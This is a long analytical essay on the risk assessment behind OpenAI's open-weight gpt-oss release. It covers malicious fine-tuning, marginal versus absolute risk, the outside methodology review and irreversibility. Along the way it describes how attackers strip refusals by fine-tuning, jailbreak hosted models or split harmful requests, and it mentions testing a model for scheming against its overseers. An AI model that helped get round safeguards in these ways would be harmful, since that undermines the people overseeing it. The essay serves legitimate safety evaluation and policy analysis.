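Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* describes how independent the attempts are. If *α* is 1, the attempts are fully independent, and the formula is the ordinary one for succeeding at least once. A smaller *α* means that a model that failed once will probably fail again in the same way, so each extra attempt helps less.

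The values here are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and the target score is 75 per cent. The model reaches the target when 0.8^(*k*^*α*) falls to 0.25, which requires *k*^*α* to be about 6.2. Seven independent attempts are enough, but if *α* is 0.31, the model needs about 360 attempts.

| Attempts | Independent (*α* = 1) | Strongly correlated (*α* = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
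| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 79% | 33% |
| 12 | 93% | 38% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 61% |
| 360 | nearly 100% | 75% |

From the real scores, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. The estimate is naive, as they acknowledge, because the curve always approaches 100 per cent, which assumes that the model could solve every challenge given enough tries. If the model can't solve some challenges at all, the true number is higher, and 75 per cent may be out of reach.

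The paper also doesn't explain its choice of target. A caption gives the goal as 50 per cent, which it calls "professional human level", although the team says elsewhere that it had no human baseline. With this formula, reaching 50 per cent takes at most half as many attempts as reaching 75 per cent, and far fewer if the attempts are strongly correlated. The estimate of 367 attempts is therefore less reassuring if 50 per cent is the worrying level.

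### Matching the tests to the definition

Wallace and colleagues argue that a good score would not prove that a model is High, but that a poor one strongly suggests it lacks skills needed to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. This is convincing for whole operations, because the ranges are easier than real company networks and their weaknesses are mostly well known. A model that fails all five, with a dozen attempts at each, is very unlikely to manage an operation against a reasonably hardened target, unless OpenAI missed a great deal in testing it.

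The argument applies less easily to vulnerabilities. Only the CTFs test that skill directly, and the model's score on them was middling. The argument also depends on a judgement about o3, for which OpenAI has never published a cyber threshold. In the model card, OpenAI says it compares CTF scores with the thresholds in its framework, but the framework gives no numbers for them. The unpublished thresholds OpenAI mentioned to METR (2025) were only for biology and chemistry.

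CTFs are also an imperfect stand-in for finding real vulnerabilities. A CTF challenge always contains a flaw and its program is usually small, while someone looking for an exploitable fault in widely used software may have to search a huge body of code that contains none. CTFs are therefore easier than the real task, and a middling score on them is some evidence that the model would do badly on real software. But OpenAI did not report testing gpt-oss on real software, even though Wallace and colleagues cite academic work in which models found real vulnerabilities.

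Outside tests of o3 give OpenAI's conclusion some support. Before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the security firm Pattern Labs tested how well they could evade detection, attack simulated networks, and find and exploit vulnerabilities. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled operator.

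The same tests also show a weakness in using o3 as the only point of comparison. o4-mini succeeded at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities 34 per cent of the time and o3 only 29 per cent, although o3 is the stronger model overall. A model can therefore trail o3 in general ability and still match or beat it at this skill. gpt-oss-120b is close to o4-mini in general ability, so a similar outside test of the fine-tuned version would have been useful, but OpenAI reports none.

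OpenAI later moved its tests closer to its definition. Its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists professional CTFs, the ranges and CVE-Bench, which measures whether models can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. By then OpenAI had also described High more concretely. According to TechInformed, a High model could either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. The zero-day condition sounds harder to meet than the framework's "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", but assisting an intrusion is easier than automating an operation from end to end. The gpt-oss tests did not measure zero-day discovery, and only the runs with hints might have measured help to a human intruder.

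### Attackers with time and a private copy

Wallace and colleagues recognise that whether 367 attempts are practical depends on the attacker. Hundreds of failed break-ins on a live system would probably alert the defenders, but nobody sees the failures in a private *sandbox*, an isolated test environment. The researchers accept that so many trials may be feasible there, for example for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities.

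gpt-oss-120b runs on one processor. If an attempt took an hour and the processor cost two dollars an hour (both assumptions), 367 attempts would cost $734. Checking the results would also cost little, because the attacker could test each exploit on their own copy of the software. One good vulnerability in a popular program could be enough, so the attacker would not need to succeed against three-quarters of targets.

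This is the work described in the vulnerability part of the High definition. So the retry estimate is good evidence that the model could not hack live systems by trying repeatedly, but weak evidence that it could not help someone find vulnerabilities offline.

The best reply is that retries help only if the model has a reasonable chance to begin with. Suppose its chance of finding a flaw in real software is 0.1 per cent per attempt instead of 20. By the same illustrative formula, it would need about 1,400 independent attempts, or more than 13 billion strongly correlated ones, to have a 75 per cent chance of finding one. There is no published figure for real software, so it is impossible to say whether 0.1 or 20 per cent is closer to the truth for gpt-oss.

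Defenders can run the same search on their own code, and the model is free to them too. This helps most where maintainers are active and users install updates quickly. Many organisations take months to install a fix, and an attacker who finds the flaw first can use it during that time.

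## Whether the release added risk to what was already available

OpenAI judged the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be below High in both domains, but only narrowly in biology. Even if that judgement was slightly wrong, the release would have done limited harm if attackers could already download an equally capable open model. In the model card, OpenAI compared its model with other open models on biology and concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

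### Fixed and moving baselines

*Absolute risk* is the risk a model poses by itself, judged against a fixed standard. *Marginal risk* is the risk its release adds beyond that of the models and tools already available. If anyone can already download a dangerous model, an exact copy of it would have a high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the standard stays fixed. To judge whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier, OpenAI instead compared it with the open models of mid-2025, a baseline that rises whenever somebody publishes a better open model.

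The choice of baseline can determine whether a release appears to add much risk. In an invented example, a novice has a 5 per cent chance of completing a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, a 15 per cent chance with the best open model of June 2025, and a 16 per cent chance with a new model. The new model more than triples the novice's chances compared with 2021 but adds one percentage point compared with June 2025.

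Each baseline gives odd results in some cases. The fixed baseline might require OpenAI to withhold a model that gives attackers nothing they don't already have. The moving baseline could allow a developer to publish a model that triples a novice's chances of success, on the grounds that another company had already published one nearly as dangerous.

### What section 4.3 permits

OpenAI does address marginal risk in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, but for a narrower purpose. The section allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve.

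The section doesn't change the thresholds. A model that gives novices meaningful help compared with what was available in 2021 is still High, however many similar models exist. OpenAI didn't rely on the section for gpt-oss and had no reason to, because a model below High has no required safeguards to relax. OpenAI also didn't claim that any rival open model had reached High.

OpenAI volunteered the comparison with open models. One reading is that the comparison was an extra condition for release, and that OpenAI would have held back a model below the High capability threshold if the model was well ahead of every open rival. That would have been stricter than its own rules. But OpenAI didn't publish a figure for what would count as a significant advance, or say what it would have done if it had found one.

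The comparison could also have guarded against errors in OpenAI's tests. If the tests had underestimated gpt-oss, they would probably have underestimated competing models too, and the difference between them would still have been small. This seems the more valuable use of the comparison, given how much the conclusion about biology depended on a few tests of protocol debugging. But this protection extends only to the skills that the tests measure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they did not measure.

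### How the rivals scored

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, an updated version of the reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Partway through testing, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. Both are strong open models from Chinese companies, and OpenAI added them to its own tests. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so it compared gpt-oss only with R1-0528.

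The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with these models, according to Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | Rivals in the comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | All three | No lead; the differences were within noise |
| Tacit knowledge | Kimi K2 | About equal |
| ProtocolQA | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Slightly ahead |
| TroubleshootingBench | All three | Ahead by a statistically significant margin |
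| SecureBio's four tests, on average | DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | Ahead by about 3 to 5 points |

The fine-tuned model matched or beat its rivals on each of these tests. Wallace and colleagues call it "in general" the most capable of the open-weight models. In the model card, OpenAI made the milder claim that gpt-oss-120b had the highest score on some tests but that no single open model was consistently better than the others.

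The TroubleshootingBench result is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion. The paper's introduction describes the fine-tuned models as "within noise or marginally above" the best existing open models on biology, but on TroubleshootingBench even the ordinary gpt-oss beat all three rival open models by a statistically significant margin. So gpt-oss improved on other open models most clearly in protocol debugging, the skill that mattered most for the threshold.

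A significant difference can still be small. No model reached the expert threshold on this test, so gpt-oss may have been the best of several models that were all poor at the task. OpenAI claimed roughly this, and the reading is reasonable, but it depends on the absolute score as well as the comparison.

OpenAI's argument also relied heavily on the newer models. SecureBio, the only outside organisation to run the comparison, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528. OpenAI noted that the browsing software SecureBio used with R1-0528 made that result somewhat uncertain. OpenAI then ran follow-up comparisons and found Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

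If OpenAI had not delayed the release in June, it could have compared gpt-oss only with R1-0528, and the fine-tuned model would have been ahead on most of the tests. The delay made the added risk look smaller, although gpt-oss itself stayed the same. Marginal risk depends on what else is available at the time of release, so this isn't a criticism of OpenAI. But it means a company can sometimes improve its case by waiting a few weeks for a competitor's release.

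Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how much gpt-oss added to the cybersecurity risk from existing open models, because their only baseline in cybersecurity was o3, a closed model. They had evidence only that the absolute cybersecurity risk from gpt-oss was low. They nonetheless describe their estimate of marginal risk, which they call noisy, as covering cybersecurity as well as biology.

### Rivals that nobody fine-tuned

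The comparison was uneven because, of the open models, only gpt-oss received malicious fine-tuning and, in OpenAI's own tests, had access to a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities.

This unfairness helps OpenAI's argument. Let *A* be the score of gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning, *B* the score of a rival as published, and *B\** the score that the rival would reach after the same treatment. OpenAI measured *A* − *B*. The worst-case difference between the two models is *A* − *B\**. An attacker can always leave the rival as it is, so *B\** cannot be lower than *B*, and

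*A* − *B\** ≤ *A* − *B*.

Apart from noise, the true gap is therefore no larger than the one OpenAI measured. If gpt-oss was four points ahead of an untrained rival, it would be at most four points ahead of a trained one, and it might be behind. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that most of the differences in setup favoured their own model, so if another model still did better, it really was more capable.

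They also tried to estimate how much a browser would add to an open model by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that appears to run on a version of DeepSeek's R1 adapted for browsing. This is only a rough substitute, because Perplexity built the tool for ordinary customers and had no reason to train it on biological threats.

The fairest comparison with the three rival models uses the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. In that comparison, Wallace and colleagues found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the tests. This is good evidence about people who use the models as published, but weak evidence about attackers who train them.

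A critic can accept all of this and still object that nobody measured *B\**. The inequality shows that gpt-oss did not add much to what was available, but not how dangerous the available models were. OpenAI's own results give some reason for concern. An attacker could remove the refusals of Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking and add a browser, the two changes that had helped gpt-oss most in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was not far below the High threshold, so if a rival model matched it without any training, that model might cross the threshold after training.

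In that case, OpenAI would have been right that gpt-oss added little, but the more important finding would have been that a High-capability model was already free to download. OpenAI could not have known whether this was so. Section 4.3 of the framework requires strong evidence for such a claim, and tests on models in their published form fall well short of that standard.

I think this objection is correct, but it applies more to the state of knowledge about open models than to OpenAI's decision. It is also a little unfair to expect one company to pay for worst-case tests of its competitors' products, since those competitors and governments were better placed to do it.

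The comparison with closed models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an attacker could already get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Real attackers would usually get less from o3, because they would have to get past its refusals while OpenAI monitored the traffic. Treating the unrestricted o3 as already available would therefore make the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller than it was.

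### Cost and reliability

Wallace and colleagues note that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, and that how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes up answers, could also matter. Two models with the same score may therefore not be equally useful to an attacker.

gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than its rivals. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, Kimi K2 about a trillion, and the largest Qwen 3 about 235 billion, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Each token also passes through only 5.1 billion of those parameters, against 37 billion for R1. An attacker can run gpt-oss-120b on a single processor, while R1 in its published form needs several. For a state or a rich group this hardly matters. For a person working alone, a model that matches R1 on one machine could be a real gain, and no test of accuracy would detect it.

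The model's small size is also a drawback, because small models know less. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8 per cent correctly and 78.2 per cent incorrectly without a browser, compared with 23.4 and 75.0 per cent for o4-mini. On PersonQA, which asks about people, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49.1 per cent of the time and o4-mini 36.1 per cent. A browser reduces such mistakes, but a novice often can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one, and a wrong reagent could waste weeks of work.

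OpenAI did not publish these figures for the rival models, so it is hard to say which of the two effects is larger. I suspect low cost matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker can run a model hundreds of times and check the results automatically, and unreliability matters more in biology, where finding each mistake is slow and expensive.

A release can also add risk through later models. Other developers can study gpt-oss, build on it, or train their own models on its answers and visible reasoning, which is called *distillation*. If this helps them produce stronger open models sooner, some of the resulting risk comes from the gpt-oss release, but a comparison made on the day of release would not include it. The effect may have been small, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot already had models of similar strength and their own ways of training them.

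### The ratchet

If every developer publishes only models that are barely better than the best open model so far, each release adds very little, but together the releases can still take open models from harmless to dangerous. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, to avoid a series of releases that "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any clear jump.

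In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, High begins at 100 on a scale of biological capability, the best open model scores 80, and developers regard a lead of up to four points as insignificant. That tolerance is realistic, since Wallace and colleagues report that the confidence intervals on some of their tests are several percentage points wide.

| Release | Score | Lead over the previous best | Lead over the starting point | Marginal test | Absolute test |
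|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 | 4 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 88 | 4 | 8 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 92 | 4 | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| Fourth | 96 | 4 | 16 | Pass | Pass |
| Fifth | 100 | 4 | 20 | Pass | Fail |

No developer in this example breaks its own rule or lies about its results. If three companies each publish two models a year, the fifth release arrives within ten months. A stricter tolerance only delays the process. With a limit of two points, open models reach High after ten releases instead of five. Only a tolerance of zero stops the process, and developers cannot enforce that with noisy test scores.

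The steps are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. If novices fail mainly because of one difficult stage, the first four releases might change almost nothing and the fifth might get many of them past that stage. A developer looking only at the size of its own step would see no difference between the fourth release and the fifth.

Developers could stop the ratchet by freezing the baseline, for example by agreeing that no open model may score more than ten points above the best open model of August 2025. That rule would block the third release in the table. Or they could add a ceiling that applies regardless of what others have published. OpenAI's framework does both in biology, since High is a ceiling and its baseline is frozen at 2021.

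So the ratchet could not have carried OpenAI itself past High if it measured its models correctly and followed its rules. Section 4.3 may be an exception. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards once another developer has published an unprotected High model, if doing so does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk". That condition is a test of marginal risk, and the second High model would meet it much more easily than the first.

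Other developers don't have to adopt OpenAI's ceiling, and they now compare their own models to a baseline that includes gpt-oss, as Reflection's report on Beam does. Reflection didn't use the comparison to excuse a dangerous release, but a developer that did could raise the baseline for the next release.

### Is marginal risk the right test?

The argument for assessing marginal risk is that it measures what a release decision changes. If attackers can already download a model as good as gpt-oss, keeping gpt-oss private would protect almost nobody, and it would deprive researchers, small companies and people defending their own networks of a useful tool. If a careful company applied an absolute risk test while its competitors ignored it, the main effect would be to lose users to those competitors.

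NTIA used this kind of reasoning in its 2024 report on open weights. It considered the risks that widely available weights add to those of closed models and other technology, partly so that the government would not restrict open models more tightly than equally risky alternatives. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out later, and recommended that the government keep monitoring. It also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

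NTIA, however, was asking about open models as a group. In the example above, a government that compared a world with all five releases to a world with none would find a difference of 20 points, while each developer would find that its own release made a difference of four. So marginal risk can be a sensible basis for policy on open models but a poor basis for a single company's decision, because the company's calculation leaves out the releases of other companies that will reason the same way.

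An estimate of marginal risk is also only as reliable as its baseline, the developer's measure of what existing models can do. The easiest mistake is to overestimate those models, which makes the developer's own release appear to add less risk. OpenAI avoided this by comparing a fine-tuned version of its model with rival models it had not fine-tuned. A less careful developer could compare its own model without fine-tuning to a competitor's fine-tuned one.

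I think marginal risk works well as a second test but badly as the only one. If a release must pass both tests, a company can refuse to publish a model that is below the High threshold but far ahead of every open rival, and nobody can use those rivals to justify releasing a model above the threshold. If passing either test is enough, each release can raise the baseline for the next without limit. OpenAI's decision fits the stricter rule, because gpt-oss first passed the absolute test by staying below High. But Wallace and colleagues base their view that the marginal risk was small on both the absolute level of risk and the comparison with other open models, and OpenAI never said that future releases would have to pass both tests.

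### Open models in 2026

The open models that OpenAI used in its comparison were out of date within a year. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which the UK's AI Security Institute judged in July 2026 to be significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills. The institute had earlier placed GLM 5.2, another Chinese open model, at about the level of Anthropic's hosted model Opus 4.5.

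These tests may underestimate both models. Kimi K3 uses many tokens, so a test that stops at 100 million may end before reaching the limit of the model's abilities. GLM 5.2 reportedly gets worse as its context grows, which better software around the model might partly correct. OpenAI faced the same problem in its cyber tests of gpt-oss.

For the ratchet, the more serious limitation is that the Institute compares open models with the frontier, which keeps advancing. An open model can be well behind systems that improve as quickly as OpenAI's did in late 2025 and still be far stronger than o3. A gap between open and closed models gives defenders some time to prepare, because they can use the stronger hosted systems first, but it doesn't show that the open model is below the High threshold.

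OpenAI's framework covers only OpenAI's own models, so Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2 could pass the threshold without anyone having to announce it. To find out whether one had, someone would have to put the model through malicious fine-tuning and compare the result with a fixed standard.

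## What the outside reviewers checked

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine its malicious fine-tuning: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. Their job was to improve the test, and OpenAI did not ask them whether it should publish the weights. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on half.

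### Reviewing a method

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. In an *independent evaluation*, an outside team tests a model with its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about what the model can do. In a *methodology review*, outsiders examine how the developer tests the model and interprets the results, and may never use the model themselves. In *expert probing*, specialists try the model on problems from their own work and rate how useful it is.

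None of these is a judgement on release. Reviewers who agree that a test was fair can still disagree about whether the developer should publish the model, because that also depends on the benefits of publishing, which models are already available and how much risk is acceptable.

gpt-oss got mainly a methodology review. OpenAI explains that malicious fine-tuning needs infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so an outside team working alone would probably not have learned much about the worst case. It thought reviewers would be more useful checking its method than repeating the work with fewer resources.

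This is a good reason for OpenAI to do the fine-tuning itself, but a weaker reason to keep outsiders from testing the result, because testing a model costs much less than training it. SecureBio tested the biology version, but OpenAI reports no outside test of the cyber version. By contrast, outside teams evaluated GPT-5, which OpenAI launched only two days after gpt-oss, for its ability to work autonomously, scheme against its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. GPT-5 was the stronger model, so it needed more testing, but OpenAI could also withdraw it, which it could not do with gpt-oss once the weights were public.

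### What the reviewers saw

According to METR, OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of its paper and a detailed description of the training data and tasks. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned by the same method, and the reviewers also got transcripts of that model's tests. They then questioned the OpenAI researchers in a meeting that OpenAI says lasted one hour.

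METR writes that OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b "in light of" the recommendations, so the reviewers were probably commenting on a plan and a trial run on o4-mini. That model was a reasonable substitute because the two have similar general ability. But gpt-oss had its own recurring problems in long cyber tasks, and a reviewer who had read the transcripts of those tests might have suggested an easy fix.

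OpenAI also required each recommendation to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of these rules also allowed suggestions for safeguards. METR made one such suggestion, which was low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it.

The limit of fourteen business days, just under three weeks, meant OpenAI could act on the advice before the launch, but it also ruled out the studies from which OpenAI would have learned the most about novices. Active Site's laboratory trial, which was running that same summer, took eight weeks, not counting design and recruitment. A reviewer who thought OpenAI should run such a trial before publishing anything could not have recommended it within the rules.

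### Counting the recommendations

OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. METR reports that it made 17 recommendations, 6 of them highly urgent, and that OpenAI implemented 8.

These figures seem inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But if METR made six of the 12 urgent ones, the others made six urgent recommendations, one more than their total.

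The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI merged duplicates. Suppose SecureBio or Kang marked as urgent something that METR had also suggested but considered less pressing. OpenAI would then have counted it once in the total and placed it among the urgent items. A single overlap of this kind is enough to make all the published numbers fit, as in this reconstruction:

| | All | Acted on | Urgent | Urgent and acted on |
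|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by METR, including one that another reviewer also made | 17 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Made only by SecureBio or Kang | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI's totals | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |

Neither organisation has confirmed this, and OpenAI may have grouped the items differently. Its appendix lists 10 adopted changes instead of 11, and some entries seem to combine several requests.

The table lists nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, which is the number METR says OpenAI claimed, but METR counts eight. The difference is almost certainly METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI says it "clarified the preparedness criteria" and lists the request as adopted, while METR counts it as only partly addressed.

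Whichever way OpenAI grouped the items, the three urgent recommendations it declined are not among METR's six. They must have come from SecureBio or Kang, or from a METR suggestion that one of them considered more urgent than METR did. OpenAI doesn't attribute recommendations to reviewers, and METR, whose urgent requests it mostly accepted, appears to be the only reviewer that has published an account of the review.

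### What OpenAI changed

The table shows METR's six urgent requests and what OpenAI did about them.

| Request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Corrected the test, which had overestimated performance, and reran all models |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing at test time | Published such results for one biology test and for the hacking challenges |
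| Clarify assumptions about attackers with few resources | Described its simulated attacker and left cost estimates for later |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published scores for a version with only its refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for High and justify including ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counted all the recommendations as implemented except those on criteria. That was generous for the recommendation on attackers with few resources, because the section of the paper that METR cites describes only a well-funded attacker.

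The new training data were the most useful change. They gave the model practice at debugging protocols, which gave it a better chance of crossing the threshold. The reviewers had therefore pushed OpenAI to test the point on which its case depended. Wallace and colleagues instead attribute the change to their own early experiments, and both accounts may be true.

OpenAI credits the reviewers with several other changes. It added TroubleshootingBench, replaced an outdated virology test with SecureBio's latest version, tried letting the model choose among several possible next steps in the hacking tests, and checked its training settings with other researchers at the company. It also explained who its human experts were and how it calculated their scores.

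OpenAI implemented five of METR's seven suggestions about elicitation but only two of its six suggestions for additional evaluations. Lack of time is a plausible reason, since a new test often needs new questions and a new group of human experts to set a baseline. METR publicly described only its urgent requests, so outsiders can't tell what the other four evaluations would have measured.

### The urgent requests that OpenAI declined

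One reviewer wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N scaffolding in all its tests, but OpenAI declined because it expected full reruns to add little. The paper itself gives reason to doubt that expectation, because Wallace and colleagues list best-of-N with a language model as judge among the methods that "could help boost performance" beyond what they achieved.

Another urgent request was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High. OpenAI defended the test and said that broader changes to its criteria were "out of scope for this release". Dropping ProtocolQA would probably not have changed the verdict, because the fine-tuned model also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, but the verdict would have depended much more on that one small test.

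The remaining request was about attackers who put most questions to a strong hosted model and turn to an open model only when the hosted one refuses. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate the combined score by counting the hosted model's refusals as zero, then replacing those zeros with the open model's scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model answers 70 of 100 questions, gets 42 right and refuses the other 30. If an open model gets 12 of those 30 right, a person with both models gets 54 right answers instead of 42. This gain of 12 is a more realistic measure of the open model's contribution than a comparison of the two models' separate scores.

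OpenAI answered that hosted models did not refuse on most of its tests, whose questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. If a hosted model refuses nothing, the combined score equals the hosted model's score, so the calculation adds no information. That is correct, but it also shows a weakness in the tests, because hosted models would refuse an attacker's dangerous questions.

OpenAI acknowledged one exception, the long-form questions about biological weapons. The calculation would probably have shown a large gain there, because a model that refuses to answer scores zero, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the expert baseline. But the rival open models had done about as well on those questions, so adding one of them to a hosted model would have produced about the same gain. The result would have been a useful warning about open models in general but would have shown little about what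 gpt-oss added to them. OpenAI's decision not to do the calculation therefore probably made little difference to the case for this release.

### Confidentiality and approval

METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to send its post about the review to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a passage that compared the published paper with an earlier draft. The passage was in the part of the post about METR's request for clear criteria. OpenAI regards the contents of drafts as confidential. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

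The post suggests that OpenAI did not use its approval to suppress criticism. In it, METR criticises OpenAI for withholding its thresholds, publishes a lower tally than the one it attributes to OpenAI, and discloses both that it removed a passage and what the passage was about.

However, the missing passage is about the one urgent request that METR considers only partly met. Without it, readers can't tell whether the draft's criteria were clearer or less clear than the published paper's, or what else OpenAI changed. Those changes would have been useful evidence about how OpenAI decides what counts as High.

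In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. One agreement lets an assessor publish non-commercial research only if the research discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it checks such publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't bar it from withholding approval for other reasons. So outsiders depend partly on OpenAI's restraint, which it seems to have shown in METR's case.

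Under another excerpt, confidentiality expires two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's agreement may differ. If it contains this clause, METR could describe the missing comparison starting in the summer of 2027.

OpenAI also offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models. Some decline, and payment never depends on the findings. OpenAI does not say which of the gpt-oss reviewers accepted. Assessors' need for access is probably a bigger threat to their independence than payment. An organisation that studies advanced models relies on the companies that build them for access, so it has a reason to avoid quarrels with them whether or not it is paid.

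### SecureBio as tester

SecureBio reviewed OpenAI's method and tested the fine-tuned model it produced. It was the only outside organisation that OpenAI reports giving the testing role. Its evaluation included knowledge tests, design problems, red-teaming and tasks in which the model worked as an agent. Like OpenAI, SecureBio found that the model performed at or below the level of o3.

SecureBio's evaluation is better evidence about gpt-oss than anything METR could provide, because SecureBio examined the model itself. However, OpenAI did the fine-tuning, so SecureBio could measure how capable the resulting model was but could not determine whether a better attacker could have made it more capable.

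The testing was also not fully independent. Wallace and colleagues say they ran the automated tests with SecureBio, which had written some of the questions in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI published a summary of SecureBio's findings on gpt-oss, but SecureBio does not appear to have published its own report.

SecureBio has since published such reports on OpenAI's hosted models. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. SecureBio itself reported that the model exceeded all the expert scores on its knowledge tests. In its later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio wrote that OpenAI had suggested ways to get the most out of the model but that it "retained autonomy" over its methods. A similar report on gpt-oss would have let readers check OpenAI's summary against the tester's own account.

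### Peer review at a conference

The paper later went through peer review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to ICLR, an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of submissions, weighs the reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion, and adds a personal assessment.

That year, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and shared the names of authors and reviewers widely. The organisers changed the final stage of reviewing and gave area chairs more time. ICLR later found that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years. So acceptance probably still means that specialists considered the paper a sound contribution to research.

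Peer review could not have affected the release, because the organisers aimed to announce decisions by 26 January 2026, more than five months after gpt-oss became available to download. Peer reviewers also do not normally see the kind of private material that METR and the others received, such as OpenAI's descriptions of its training data.

### How far the review supports the release

In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its methodology. It later described their work as "confirmation of the claims". METR described its role more narrowly, saying it did not attempt an overall assessment of the model's capabilities or evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI had asked it to consider whether the justifications for the High threshold were clear, but not whether they were valid. The review also excluded attackers with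 more resources than OpenAI assumed.

OpenAI's case depends on its measured score, plus whatever a better attacker could add, staying below the High threshold. Most of METR's urgent recommendations were meant to reduce what an attacker could add or to make the measured score more accurate. SecureBio measured the biology score again with its own tests. No outsider measured how much a better attacker could add or assessed whether OpenAI had set the threshold in the right place, and METR could not even find out what the threshold was.

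The review is therefore good evidence that OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly than it would have alone. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing the urgent advice it refused, with its reasons. This doesn't mean the reviewers supported the release, because they could have thought every test was excellent and still believed OpenAI should keep the weights private.

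## What changes when a release cannot be undone

The reviewers' advice was useful because OpenAI could still change its tests or hold back the model. Once the company published the weights on 5 August 2025, finding a mistake could no longer stop the release. A release is *irreversible* if the developer cannot end other people's access to the model or change the copies they already have. OpenAI could ask websites to stop offering gpt-oss, or publish an improved version, but anyone who had kept the original weights could continue to use them.

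### What OpenAI gave up

Irreversibility has several separate consequences:

- *No recall.* OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than the tests suggested.
- *No later safeguards.* OpenAI cannot add a protection it invents next year to copies that people already have.
- *No sight of misuse.* People run the model on their own machines, so OpenAI may never learn what they do with it.
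- *Improving attacks on a fixed model.* The weights stay the same while training methods, tools and the programs around models get better.

The effect of improving attacks is the easiest to overlook, because the file stays the same. OpenAI's argument holds only if *S* + *g* < *T*, where *S* is the score it measured, *g* is what the best realistic attacker could add and *T* is the threshold. People rarely forget a method that works, so *g* can grow after release but is unlikely to shrink. In biology, OpenAI defines High relative to the tools available in 2021, so *T* does not rise to compensate. A model could therefore be below High at release and above it two years later, even if OpenAI made no mistake in its tests.

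Hosted models age in the same way, but OpenAI can respond.

| What OpenAI learns after the release | If it hosts the model | If people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Users have found a new jailbreak | Block it for everyone | Fix it in a later model |
| A hostile group is using the model | Close its accounts and investigate | Usually does not find out, and cannot cut the group off |
| A new method makes the model more capable | Retest and restrict access | Retest and warn people |
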